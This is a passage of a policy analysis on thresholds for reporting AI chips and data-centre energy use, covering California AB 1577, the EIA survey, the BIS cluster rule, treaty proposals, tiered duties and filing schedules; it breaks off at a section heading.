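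**California.** The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026) excludes facilities with an electrical capacity below 10 MW from its definition of a data centre. It doesn't define "electrical capacity", so it's unclear whether the law covers a site with 8 MW of computers and a total load of 10 MW. The ambiguity matters much less above the threshold, because operators must separately report the peak capacity in their grid request, maximum load, installed IT capacity, total energy use, PUE and electricity generated on site. National Law Review expects California's package of data centre laws generally to take effect on January 1, 2027, but the state's Energy Commission still has to decide how and when operators will file under AB 1577.

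The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, does not yet have a national survey of data centres. In 2024 it started a survey of cryptocurrency miners under emergency powers but halted it after two companies sued, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*. In an April 2026 letter, EIA (2026) told Senator Elizabeth Warren that it would run voluntary pilots in several states and then develop a mandatory survey.

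The EIA proposed the national survey on November 27. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 respondents to spend a combined 12,200 hours a year on it, or just under nine hours each. The combined figure is a little more than twice the total BIS estimated for its own survey, which at most 15 companies would have had to answer. Comments are open until January 26, 2027. The notice does not include the questions or, despite the plan in the April letter, specify whether answering would be mandatory.

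The AI Environmental Impacts Act, a federal bill, would require operators to report on energy, water, pollution and electronic waste. The EPA would publish the reports, except for confidential business information. An operator more than six months late in filing could face a penalty based on the size of its facilities and the length of the delay. According to Broadband Breakfast, a 2024 version would have made participation voluntary and had no power threshold. Neither chamber has voted on the new version.

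The bill also has the broadest grouping rule, which treats facilities on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" as one. It doesn't define "connected". If sharing a substation counts as being connected, the rule captures local burden on the grid, which suits an environmental law. If a fibre link counts, Microsoft's sites near Atlanta and in Wisconsin would be one data centre, which might suit an AI rule but would make little sense for protecting local air and water.

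Other rules group buildings differently. The EIA survey would treat buildings that share power and cooling as one campus, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Under the EU regulation, one data centre can occupy several buildings, but on a campus with several data centres, each operator reports separately. California's law has no clause on adding facilities together, so four neighbouring 9 MW buildings could all be exempt if each counts as its own facility.

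A data centre under construction in Vernon, an industrial suburb of Los Angeles, shows how much the choice of power measure can matter. *Rep. Barragán Wants the EPA to Publish Annual Data* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the site has 49.5 MW of secured power capacity, according to its developer, Goodman Group. That would be enough to run about 31,000 H100s or 20,000 GB300 GPUs. If 49.5 MW is also the site's maximum rated capacity, and its peak load stays within that, the site is 0.5 MW below the federal bill's 50 MW threshold. But developers usually use "secured power" to mean the supply they have arranged, and the bill doesn't use the term. The electrical equipment might have a higher rating, and on-site generators could raise the total. A 1 MW facility on a connected site would also bring the combined capacity above 50 MW. The bill also requires that the site run AI at scale, which can't be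 determined from its power capacity. The site is well above California's 10 MW threshold.

Some megawatt thresholds do not require the owner to report. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, has a 20 MW threshold. In the version the Senate passed, described in TechRadar's *Is it a perfect bill?*, this threshold determines which data centres come under federal financial protections meant to make them pay more of the cost of supplying them. The Act also directs the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its yearly survey of the electricity industry, according to 商傳媒. The same article reports that federal regulators approved a plan for utilities, including those on the PJM grid in the eastern United States, to list customers that use 50 MW or more. These lists would give a regulator a second source to compare with the owner's figures.

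### How well meters capture a site

The best argument for power as a measure is that, for a site on the grid, the utility has its own meter and a financial reason to keep it accurate. A chip count comes from the owner, or from sellers whose records may stop at the first buyer. The EU regulation requires operators to meter total energy where it enters the data centre and IT energy at the backup power units that feed the computers, and to keep records of the measurement points and devices for at least ten years. An inspector could compare the operator's readings with the electricity bill.

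A large site also needs equipment that is hard to disguise. Running 100,000 H100s at full power takes about 160 MW, which requires large substations, cables and cooling plant. Smaller sites are harder to identify from outside. Much of the paperwork is also filed early. Once AB 1577 takes effect, developers in California will have to estimate a site's yearly energy use when they apply for local permits, possibly years before anyone knows which chips it will hold.

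Even so, the United States does not have good figures for individual sites. Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* explains that surveys of utility sales usually divide customers into residential, commercial, industrial and transport, so data centres are counted with other businesses. Researchers led by a team at Harvard had to estimate the 82 terawatt-hours indirectly. They identified 403 large sites from a commercial database and satellite images, then multiplied each site's capacity by the hours in a year and by an assumed rate of use. The average capacity was 39.9 MW, so the sites would have used about 141 terawatt-hours at full capacity. The researchers' total implies that the sites ran at about 58 per cent of capacity, but this reflects the assumed rate of use rather than metered consumption.

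Outside estimates can differ widely from utility records. In Virginia, the sites in the study used electricity equal to about 15 per cent of the state's sales. The state's largest utility, Dominion Energy, estimated that data centres bought 28 per cent of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold. These figures suggest that a regulator with access to utility records would find many sites that the researchers did not include. The difference between the figures doesn't measure the researchers' error, because the percentages have different denominators and the study left out smaller data centres.

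When a data centre generates power on site, its utility sees only part of its draw. The hypothetical site draws up to 47.5 MW but has only 45 MW from the grid, and its owner could buy much less by running the turbines harder. The Institute for Energy Research's *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh* repeats an estimate by the research firm Cleanview that at least 46 data centres, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts, are turning to on-site generation. The figure is third-hand and almost six times the average draw in the Harvard-led study, so it presumably includes much planned capacity. The trend is still a problem for any rule that relies on grid contracts or utility reports alone. California's law and the federal bill both deal with it by requiring operators to report electricity from their own generators.

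Owners are more willing to give power data to an agency than to the public. In Texas, 95 per cent of the projects in the audit answered the survey, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). But of the more than 400 projects that ERCOT asked, only six had agreed by December 3 to let it publish their individual answers. ERCOT thought concern about revealing exact locations was part of the reason and offered to publish only the county. An AI reporting rule would probably face the same reluctance, since it would require owners to report a site's location and contents as well as its power draw.

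### What an AI regulator could learn from an energy report

If the operator of the hypothetical site filed a complete report under California's law, an AI regulator who obtained it would know the address, the operator, the size of the computer rooms and the installed IT capacity of 44 MW, but not what that capacity was used to run.

| If the 44 MW consists of | Number of AI chips | H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed |
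|---|---|---|
| ordinary servers or bitcoin miners | 0 | 0 |
| A100 servers | 54,000 | 17,000 |
| H100 servers | 34,500 | 34,500 |
| GB300 racks | 22,600 | 57,000 |

The A100 row uses Nvidia's maximum of 6.5 kilowatts for a server with eight chips. All four sites could file nearly identical energy reports. If a bitcoin miner replaced its machines with GB300 racks that drew the same total power, its site would gain the computing capacity of tens of thousands of H100s, and its energy report might not show the change.

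The report is more useful for ruling sites out. Even if all 44 MW went to GB300 racks, the site would be well short of the 101,000 H100s in Biden's threshold. Unless fast links joined it to other sites, the regulator could set it aside and concentrate on larger ones. The power cut-off would need a margin, because owners can limit the power each chip draws and fit more chips into the same supply. This slows the chips, but often by proportionally less than it cuts their power, and their theoretical peak speed stays the same. The cut-off would also have to fall as chips become more efficient.

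A reported power draw of 200 MW would justify asking the operator about its chips, but it wouldn't prove that the site had AI chips. A power threshold low enough to catch every important AI site would also catch many ordinary ones. The purpose test in the federal bill would remove some of them, but someone would have to look at the workload, which a power threshold was supposed to avoid.

More detailed energy reports would narrow the uncertainty. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), from a Washington advocacy group, calls for mandatory reports that separate computing equipment from cooling and power delivery, and energy for training from energy for running models. These figures would help an AI regulator far more than a single total. They would be difficult to collect from a colocation operator, because its meters can show how much power a tenant's racks draw but not whether the tenant is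 training a model. California's law places the reporting duty on whoever oversees the whole facility's daily operations, regardless of who rents space in it, so the person filing may not know how tenants use the power.

The federal bill would require reports to include "performance per watt", the one item in the bill that comes closer to measuring chip quality. If the EPA defined performance as peak operations per second at a stated precision, and asked for the matching power figure, a regulator could multiply performance per watt by power to estimate the site's computing capacity. For H100 servers at full power, performance per watt would be about 0.78 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each watt of IT load. The bill leaves the method to the EPA, and an agency interested in environmental efficiency might reasonably measure something else, such as the energy a typical task uses.

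Installed demand and peak load both exclude chips in storage, such as the 20,000 boxed H100s in Halden's warehouse, while rated capacity includes finished halls that have no chips. A regulator who saw only the power figures could mistake an empty 50 MW building for a large concentration and overlook a warehouse with enough chips to fill most of that building.

The exemptions also follow energy policy. AB 1577 excludes publicly owned facilities and publicly funded research and national security facilities. An AI regulator might reasonably exempt a government's classified computers, but would probably want to know about a university cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

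An AI regulator might not be able to obtain the reports. The EU keeps data on individual sites confidential, although the Commission and the member states concerned can see it. California will publish anonymous totals and bars disclosures that would reveal a particular customer's energy use. The EIA plans to collect its survey under a 2018 confidentiality law that allows agencies to use the answers only for statistics. Even if the EIA added a question about AI chips, it could publish a national total but could not give another agency the owners' names for enforcement. To follow up on a high power figure, a regulator would need its own legal authority to ask what the site contained.

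## Where to set the number: catching too much and too little

A threshold of 1,000 H100s would require a report from a university that bought 1,200 of them to study proteins, while a threshold of 100,000 would exempt a company training a large model on 80,000. No threshold avoids both mistakes, so a drafter has to decide which one does more harm, and to whom.

If the rule covers too many owners, the burden falls first on the owners themselves. BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal would take 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each, which is roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. That would be a negligible burden for a cloud company but a noticeable one for a laboratory with ten staff. The Federal Register definition of a "company" included academic institutions and research centres, so only the high threshold kept universities out.

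Owners also have to give the government information that BIS called "extremely sensitive", and BIS asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act bars the government from disclosing the information unless the President finds that keeping it secret is contrary to the national defence, but hackers could still steal it. Thieves, competitors and foreign intelligence services could all use a file that lists where the chips are and what each company plans to build in the next six months. Every unnecessary report makes the file more valuable to them and leaves officials less time for the reports that matter.

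If the rule covers too few owners, it harms the people who rely on the list. An official with reports from 15 companies may conclude that nobody else could train a frontier model. Ansari points out that using a compute threshold means assuming it separates high-risk systems from lower-risk ones, which nobody has verified. In a treaty, the other parties would be at risk because they would have limited their own AI development based on an incomplete list.

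A threshold that is too low is also easier to correct than one that is too high. An agency soon notices that it has asked too many owners to report, because it receives useless reports, but it may never learn about the owners it left out. This favours a low threshold when the duty is light, but less so as the duty grows to include inspections or licences.

### Four proposed thresholds

The proposed thresholds range from 16 H100s to about 101,000. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the lowest, followed by *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and then *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre's essay arguing for closing off the development of AI that surpasses people. The BIS threshold is the highest. The table converts the thresholds to H100s at 16-bit precision, using Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison for Miotti's figure. The costs cover only the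 chips, at Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16.

| Proposal | Threshold | H100s at 16 bits | Cost of the chips | What happens above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | $500,000 | the chips must be in declared, monitored facilities |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 FLOP/s | about 100 | $3 million | the owner needs a licence |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 FLOP/s | about 1,000 | $32 million | the chips need regular permission from a remote controller |
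| BIS proposal | 10^20 OP/s | about 101,000 | $3.2 billion | the owner notifies BIS every quarter |

The proposal with the highest threshold imposes the lightest duty, rather than the heaviest as one might expect, because the proposals have different purposes.

The MIRI authors want to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than the 3 × 10^24 that DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Any cluster outside the system might contribute to a banned run, so they set the cluster threshold about as low as they think people could comply with and governments could enforce. Miotti and his colleagues aim to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Aguirre would allow training runs up to 10^27 FLOP and expects a very large AI industry to continue under that limit. BIS wanted to survey the leading American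 firms, which it could do without covering small owners.

The number 10^20 has also been used for purposes other than its original one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) gives it as an example of the cluster thresholds cited in regulatory proposals. Aguirre uses it as a cap on how fast anyone may run an AI system. A drafter who borrows the number should check what it was originally meant to do.

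### How long a training run would take

A threshold can be based on the time an owner would need to train a model that the government cares about. The number of chips is:

chips = operations in the run ÷ (seconds available × speed achieved per chip)

At 40 per cent of its peak, an H100 does about 396 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The table shows how many H100s an owner would need to complete runs of different sizes.

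| Training run | Where the figure appears | In 30 days | In 100 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft, ban | 980 | 290 | 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, extra duties | 9,800 | 2,900 | 800 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Biden's order, reports | 98,000 | 29,000 | 8,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre and Miotti, ban | 980,000 | 290,000 | 80,000 |

The BIS threshold is close to the computing capacity needed to perform 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. But an owner with half as many chips as the threshold could do the same training in 58 days and would not have to report the hardware. Developers often train for longer than a month. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, on up to 16,000 H100s, less than a sixth of the BIS threshold.

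If the purpose is to warn the government before a run of 10^26 FLOP, 100 days is a more realistic period than 30, and the threshold should be about 29,000 H100s. The proposal also required developers to report the runs themselves, so BIS would have learned of a declared run on a smaller cluster anyway. The lower hardware threshold would matter for an owner who hid a run or had not yet decided to start one.

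Dividing a proposal's training threshold by its hardware threshold gives the shortest time in which an owner just below the hardware threshold could reach the training threshold. For BIS, this is 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days. Aguirre would have developers register runs above 10^25 FLOP, which a cluster at his hardware threshold could reach in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. Miotti's plan also regulates runs above 10^25 FLOP, but a cluster at its hardware threshold would need 10^8 seconds, or more than three years. The plan therefore requires licences for many owners who could not carry out a regulated run on their own in any practical length of time. This helps guard against owners who pool their chips, but the extra licensing is a heavy burden if few of them would.

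The MIRI draft sets its hardware threshold at 16 H100s. An owner with that many could reach the training threshold for approval in about a week, but would need two years to reach the threshold for a ban. The draft accepts that the approval threshold can be reached quickly because models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless. It relies on the two-year wait to make a banned run impractical, and says the hardware threshold might have to be lowered to eight H100s.

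Training time is the best available justification for a rule about frontier models, because anyone can repeat the calculation and dispute its assumptions. But someone still has to choose what size of training run matters, and the four figures in the table differ by a factor of a thousand.

### How many owners would have to file

BIS justified its threshold partly by who would have to respond. It estimated that zero to 15 companies would. Zero is a surprising lower end, since BIS had sent its mandatory survey seven months earlier, but the largest clusters were then very close to the threshold. If xAI's first Memphis cluster consisted of exactly 100,000 H100s, its peak 16-bit speed was 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second, 1 per cent below the threshold.

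AI clusters have grown much larger since then. Heise's *Zettascale10* reports on Oracle's plan to connect 800,000 GPUs across several data centres, with a combined speed of up to 16 × 10^21 operations per second at 4-bit precision. That is nominally 160 times the BIS threshold. It equals 20,000 trillion operations per second per GPU, which matches the speed of a GB300 GPU with sparsity. If Oracle uses such chips, the cluster's speed at 16-bit precision without sparsity would be about 20 times the threshold. A threshold once set at the frontier would now also cover firms well behind it. BIS expected the number of respondents to grow, though it thought updates to the thresholds might limit the increase.

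The high threshold also spared BIS some legal work. A US agency normally has to analyse a proposed rule's effects on small businesses unless it certifies that the rule won't significantly affect a substantial number of them. BIS certified this because, it said, small firms don't typically have access to that much computing power. It defined a small business in this industry as one with at most $47 million in yearly revenue and 1,500 employees. At the price in the MIRI paper, $47 million buys about 1,500 H100s. With a threshold of 1,000, the certification would have been harder to defend, particularly as a start-up can have little revenue but hundreds of millions of dollars from investors.

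Nobody has published a count of owners at each of the four thresholds, but the world's supply of chips limits how many there could be. If each of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted were equivalent to one H100, they could form at most 200 groups of 101,000, 20,000 groups of 1,000, or just over a million groups of 17. The real numbers must be far lower, since a few companies own most of the chips. Even so, an agency with a few dozen staff could read every report at the highest threshold but probably not at the lowest.

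The reporting burden depends as much on the questions asked as on the threshold. If a thousand owners each spent 333 hours a year on reporting, the total would be 333,000 hours. If they instead filled in a form like the proposed American energy survey of data centres, at just under nine hours each, the total would be about 9,000 hours, slightly less than twice what BIS expected from its handful of large firms.

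A July 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, defends the much heavier duties in Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would all have to register and submit to inspections. The essay compares this to the rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which factories and pharmacies follow without most people noticing. Its guess is that Plan A would raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent and move the industry from about the 50th percentile of regulatory annoyance to the 95th. A chip expert consulted for the essay put the change at 20th to 95th.

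The comparison works well for chip factories, which are few and belong to large companies. It works less well for data centres, because the essay's summary of Plan A gives no minimum size for those that must register. A hospital with 32 H100s in a server room also hosts AI chips, and an inspection would burden it more than it would burden Google. The essay itself describes controlled-substance rules as extremely burdensome for doctors and patients, who most resemble the owners of small clusters.

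### What an agency could check

A threshold that nobody can enforce burdens only the owners who report honestly. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres become much harder for outsiders to detect below about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Cooling equipment explains most of the drop. A data centre of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large chillers or an array of cooling towers, while smaller data centres use ordinary equipment. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller buildings, so an array on such a small building stands out in satellite images.

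| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | large chiller plant or cooling towers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | no separate estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | air conditioners on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts come from a 2023 estimate and include data centres without AI chips. An inspector would have to sort through all the data centres counted, as well as factories, cold stores and bitcoin mines, which also draw steady power day and night.

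The 10 MW figure rests on thin evidence from one researcher's program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed every site below it, but there were only four smaller sites, with capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the analysis shows detection is possible at 10 MW but doesn't establish how much smaller a detectable site could be. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But the figure is based on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide the site. An owner who generated power privately would leave no trace in a utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a concealed facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

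An agency can also trace chips through sales records. Epoch AI identified the owners of 78 per cent of frontier AI chips but the sites of only 15 per cent, which supports basing the threshold on each owner's total. With sales records, an agency can check whether a company with 5,000 chips has filed, even if no satellite could pick out the building. The records are less useful after a resale, and for the roughly one million chips that may have no traceable owner. In the worst case, those chips could form ten undeclared clusters of 100,000.

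A national agency dealing mostly with law-abiding companies can therefore set its threshold well below 10,000 H100s. A treaty that has to catch a cheating government can't rely on that government's own sales records in the same way. At the 1 kilowatt per chip that Koopmanschap and Barten assume, the MIRI threshold of 16 H100s would draw about 16 kilowatts, far too little for satellites to distinguish. MIRI admits that enforcing it is likely to be challenging, and would combine sales records with inspections, whistleblowers and interviews with technicians. The 1963 test ban treaty is a more cautious precedent from arms control, since it left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

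### Data centres that only run models

The BIS wording, "for AI training", leaves out inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. This makes sense for data centres that can't train models, such as a building full of Groq chips. A data centre that serves many separate users can also manage with slower links between its machines. But the same hardware can often do both jobs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer who claims to use 80 per cent of a data centre for inference and 20 per cent for training while using all of it for one large training run. If the data centre had 200,000 H100s, the developer would report only 40,000 as being for training, far below the BIS threshold. Whether the rule applied would then depend on the developer's claim about how the chips were used, which is the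 claim that most needs checking.

A cloud provider might notice the deception from the connections between machines. The same paper warns that a developer could then describe one large run as several unrelated smaller ones, carried out in sequence. The boundary between training and inference is also unclear for honest owners. BIS defined training to include reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from their scores. Producing the answers is inference, so an owner could reasonably count the chips used for it under either category.

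Inference capacity can matter even if the owner has never trained a model. Suppose a model performs 2 × 10^12 operations for each token it produces, and the chips reach 10 per cent of their peak speed. Hardware at the BIS threshold would then produce about 5 million tokens per second, enough to run 100,000 copies of the model at once at 50 tokens per second each. A government worried about automated hacking would want to know who had that capacity.

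Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to inference, and he assumes that a single model running steadily computes at roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on. The MIRI proposal concentrates on training, to prevent dangerous models from being made at all. It says that once such a model exists, governments would also need to control inference, which would take more invasive measures. Its definition of a covered cluster still counts chips that could be configured for either purpose.

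That definition is the better choice for a reporting rule. Owners would report all AI chips above the threshold and state separately how they are used. If an owner misreported the use, the agency would have a wrong entry for a cluster it knows about, which is a much smaller problem than a missing cluster. The drawback is that more owners have to report, including companies that only run models for customers. A drafter who wants to know only about frontier training could exclude hardware that physically cannot do it, such as chips that can only run models.

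### Whether computing power is the right trigger

In 2024, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, objected to the thresholds in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*. It argued that computing power is a poor measure of a model's risk, because a harmless model might take far more computation than a better-designed but dangerous one. The center wanted BIS to use thresholds based on performance, as the US AI Safety Institute had recommended in draft guidelines on misuse. It also warned that questions about who owns and protects a model's weights would burden open-source projects, which often have informal contributors and no clear owner.

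Supporters of compute thresholds accept part of this. Al Ramiah and colleagues call compute an indirect proxy for risk, but prefer it because it is objective and lets a government act early. They reject evaluations (tests of a model's abilities) as the primary threshold because no set of tests can cover every risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives compute a more modest role, picking out the models that deserve a closer look. The MIRI researchers say they would rather limit training based on what the resulting model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training.

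Most of the center's objection doesn't apply to hardware reports. Officials can test a model for the kind of performance the center has in mind, such as whether it helps people make weapons, but they can't test a cluster that way, because its chips might later train a weather model or a chatbot. A hardware report also doesn't require anyone to identify the owner of an open-source model. The center itself said that collecting data on the American AI industry would help the government understand the industry's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and computing power is one of those capabilities.

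The objection does raise a difficulty for high hardware thresholds. If developers can make dangerous models with modest amounts of computation, smaller clusters are worth knowing about too. MIRI researchers estimate that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for its R1 model, which was close to the frontier in early 2025. About 1,000 H100s could do that much work in four months at 40 per cent of peak speed. An agency that saw only clusters of 101,000 or more would have no warning of a model trained this way. It would still know who could train the largest models, but not everyone who could train a dangerous one.

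Another suggestion is to base the threshold on companies instead of models or chips. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) proposes rules for frontier developers that might apply once a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a certain amount. A spending threshold would cover a developer that rented all its chips, and it wouldn't depend on numerical precision. On its own, however, it would be a poor trigger for hardware reports, because a company could stop buying chips and fall below the threshold while still having every chip it had bought.

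The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked BIS to collect more hardware data. Writing on its behalf in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) called for a registry of large aggregations of advanced chips that would record the individual GPUs in each cluster. He argued that cloud companies often own the chips that developers train on, so the government would get incomplete information if only developers reported.

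Chaudhry kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second from Biden's order, along with its requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, but would add other reports: chip makers would report large purchases and identify the buyers, data centres would report the types and numbers of their chips, and owners would report sales of a significant number of chips. BIS could compare these reports, and later check them against security features in the chips. This would help a lot in catching false reports from covered owners, and the sales reports might reveal some owners who should have filed and didn't.

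Chaudhry's threshold does not fit well with the rest of his proposal. He notes that capable models need less and less hardware, which is a reason to watch smaller clusters over time. The duty he proposes for data centres has no stated minimum, so it might already cover smaller clusters, in which case the registry's threshold would make little difference. A registry that follows individual chips also loses much of its value if a chip's record ends when the chip moves to a cluster of 90,000. Such a registry should have a lower threshold and require less information about each cluster.

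### Tiered duties

A rule can have several thresholds, with more demanding duties at each higher one. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) called for a threshold that captures high-risk frontier development while imposing as little as possible on everyone else, and using several thresholds is one way to meet that aim.

For example, an owner with 1,000 H100-equivalents might file a short form listing a contact name, the sites and the types of chip. At 10,000, the owner would also report the links between sites and any planned expansion. At 100,000, the agency could ask detailed questions and inspect. If 1,000 owners in the lowest tier each spent nine hours a year on reporting, 100 in the middle spent 50, and 20 at the top spent 333, the total would be about 20,700 hours a year. If all 1,120 had to meet the top tier's requirements, the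 total would be about 373,000 hours. The numbers of owners are invented, but the difference would be large for any distribution with many small owners and few large ones.

Tiers also reduce the incentive to split a cluster. A company can avoid reporting under a single threshold of 100,000 chips by dividing its chips between two subsidiaries. Under the tiered rule, both subsidiaries still file, and the agency would easily notice two related companies with 60,000 chips each. The lower tiers would also let the agency test the top threshold, since it could watch owners approach that threshold and ask why one had stopped at 99,000.

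Reports from the lowest tier would be the least reliable, because detection from outside is weakest there and the owners are the least likely to have lawyers who know about the rule. If an agency treated the short forms as a complete census, it would have the false assurance that a low threshold was supposed to prevent. It could use sales records to estimate how many chips the forms miss, and publish that estimate. More tiers also mean more thresholds for owners to dispute, so every tier should use the same unit and the same rule for grouping chips. A company could then calculate one total and use it to look up its duties.

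The MIRI paper considers tiers that apply one after another. Governments might have 10 days to declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, then another 30 days for those with more than 10,000, and so on down. Inspectors could begin with the sites that are easiest to find while intelligence agencies looked for the rest. The paper also warns that a government planning to cheat would have extra weeks to move chips into small, secret data centres. A national reporting rule could keep its tiers permanently, because an owner in the lowest one is doing nothing wrong. In a treaty to halt frontier training, the delay for smaller clusters would have to be short, because a cheating government would use them.

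## Who files, when, and how the line is kept up to date

A hypothetical data centre in Ohio holds 120,000 H100s on one fast network, which puts it above the threshold of 10^20 operations per second in President Biden's order. Four companies are involved. A landlord owns the building and supplies power and cooling. An investment fund bought the chips and leased them for four years to a cloud operator, which installed them, connected them and keeps them running. An AI developer, whose staff have never visited the building, rents 110,000 of the chips from the operator for six months.

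Biden's order required a report from anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" such a cluster. The 2024 Federal Register notice used nearly the same verbs without defining them, so each company could interpret them in its own favour.

| Company | Acquires? | Develops? | Possesses? | What it knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | no | only the building | arguably, as the machines are on its premises | address, power use |
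| Investment fund | bought chips, but not yet a cluster | no | owns the chips but has leased them out | chip models, serial numbers |
| Cloud operator | by lease | yes | yes | number of chips, network, customers |
| AI developer | rents time | no | has remote access only | what the chips are doing |

Only the cloud operator would file under a strict reading, but all four would file under a broad one, and an agency that added up their reports would count 470,000 chips instead of 120,000. Officials could use serial numbers to remove the duplicates.

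The proposal could leave some clusters with nobody clearly required to report them, which is harder to fix than an error in a report. It covered companies organised under American law and individuals located in the United States. A Norwegian cloud company operating in Ohio through a branch is neither, so it would not have to file. The fund that owns the chips could then argue that it bought only chips and never had a cluster, and the landlord could argue that it only lets the building. An American company's cluster abroad would apparently also be exempt if a subsidiary incorporated in Norway held it.

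Another gap opens when the lease ends and the fund takes back 120,000 H100s in boxes. The operator no longer has a cluster and the fund's chips aren't networked, so neither has to report anything unless it plans to have a cluster again within six months.

The cloud operator should be the main filer, since it knows most of what an agency would ask. The fund could file a short form with the serial numbers and the lessee's name, and the landlord could file one with the power supply and the occupant's name. If the operator were outside the law's jurisdiction, the full duty could pass to the fund and then to the landlord, who can't move the building abroad. The developer would need to file only if its own share exceeded the threshold, as it does here. Requiring several forms about one site would mean more paperwork and more contradictions between the forms, but an agency without inspectors would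 learn a good deal from those contradictions.

### What a filing schedule misses

BIS proposed that companies file four times a year, on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. Each notice would cover plans for the following six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and 7 days to clarify an answer.

Suppose a company has nothing to report on April 15, then takes over the Ohio cluster from its operator on April 16. Its next notice is due 90 days later. If BIS sends its questions that day, the answers are due on August 14, 120 days after the takeover. By then the cluster could have finished four consecutive training runs of 10^26 operations each, at 40 per cent of its peak speed. The proposal's separate duty to report training runs followed the same schedule, so it would not have given an earlier warning.

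The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, raised this weakness in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. It asked BIS to provide for reports outside the quarterly schedule and for voluntary reports from company staff and outsiders. For hardware, a duty to report within, say, 14 days of crossing the threshold would help more than these measures, because a takeover has a definite date.

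The proposal's wording could also miss existing clusters. It required notice of "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, so a company that bought its cluster two years ago and keeps it running may have no event to report. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says that companies must keep filing for as long as they meet the requirements. But under the rule's text, a company with no new activity can stop filing after confirming this for seven quarters, so a cluster could disappear from the reports after 21 months while still running. Requiring a report from anyone who "holds" a cluster on the filing date would fix this.

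The register in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids that problem because governments would relist every covered cluster at least every 90 days, even if nothing had changed. The 14 days' notice for transfers would reveal most movements of chips between updates. But someone could connect two registered clusters with a new cable without transferring any chips. If they did so the day after an update, the register might not show the link for three months. The register also doesn't have to include the owner, the customers or any construction plans, so an official could see that the Ohio cluster existed without learning that an AI developer had rented nearly all of it.

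### Confidentiality

BIS proposed that companies send their quarterly notices to an ordinary email address, even though the information is sensitive. It might have chosen a safer method in a final rule.

The Defense Production Act's ban on disclosure protects companies, but an agency that receives a worrying report may need to share it. IAPS wanted written criteria for when BIS could pass on safety and security information, and to whom. It suggested tagging reports about a particular issue so that selected recipients could see them for a limited time. Each new recipient could also leak the information. As a precaution, the agency could keep exact addresses in a separate file and share only a site's region and approximate size unless the recipient needs more. The four companies in Ohio should also file directly with the agency, because the landlord has no reason to see what the developer reports.

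Rival governments have exchanged more dangerous information than this. Under START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union shared the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons through a classified agreement, as Scher and colleagues point out. But keeping the list from the public would not reassure a government that feared the other party. The draft counts it as an advantage that chips in declared facilities are easier to disable if a government breaks the treaty, and a government might refuse to hand over the list for that reason.

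Chips could eventually report their own locations. In the method that Scher and Thiergart describe, a chip exchanges signals with servers around the world, and the response times show roughly where it is. This could confirm that a chip was still in the declared country without revealing which building it was in. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret cryptographic key could fake its location, and Scher and Thiergart think current chips probably need better security first.

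### How a fixed threshold drifts

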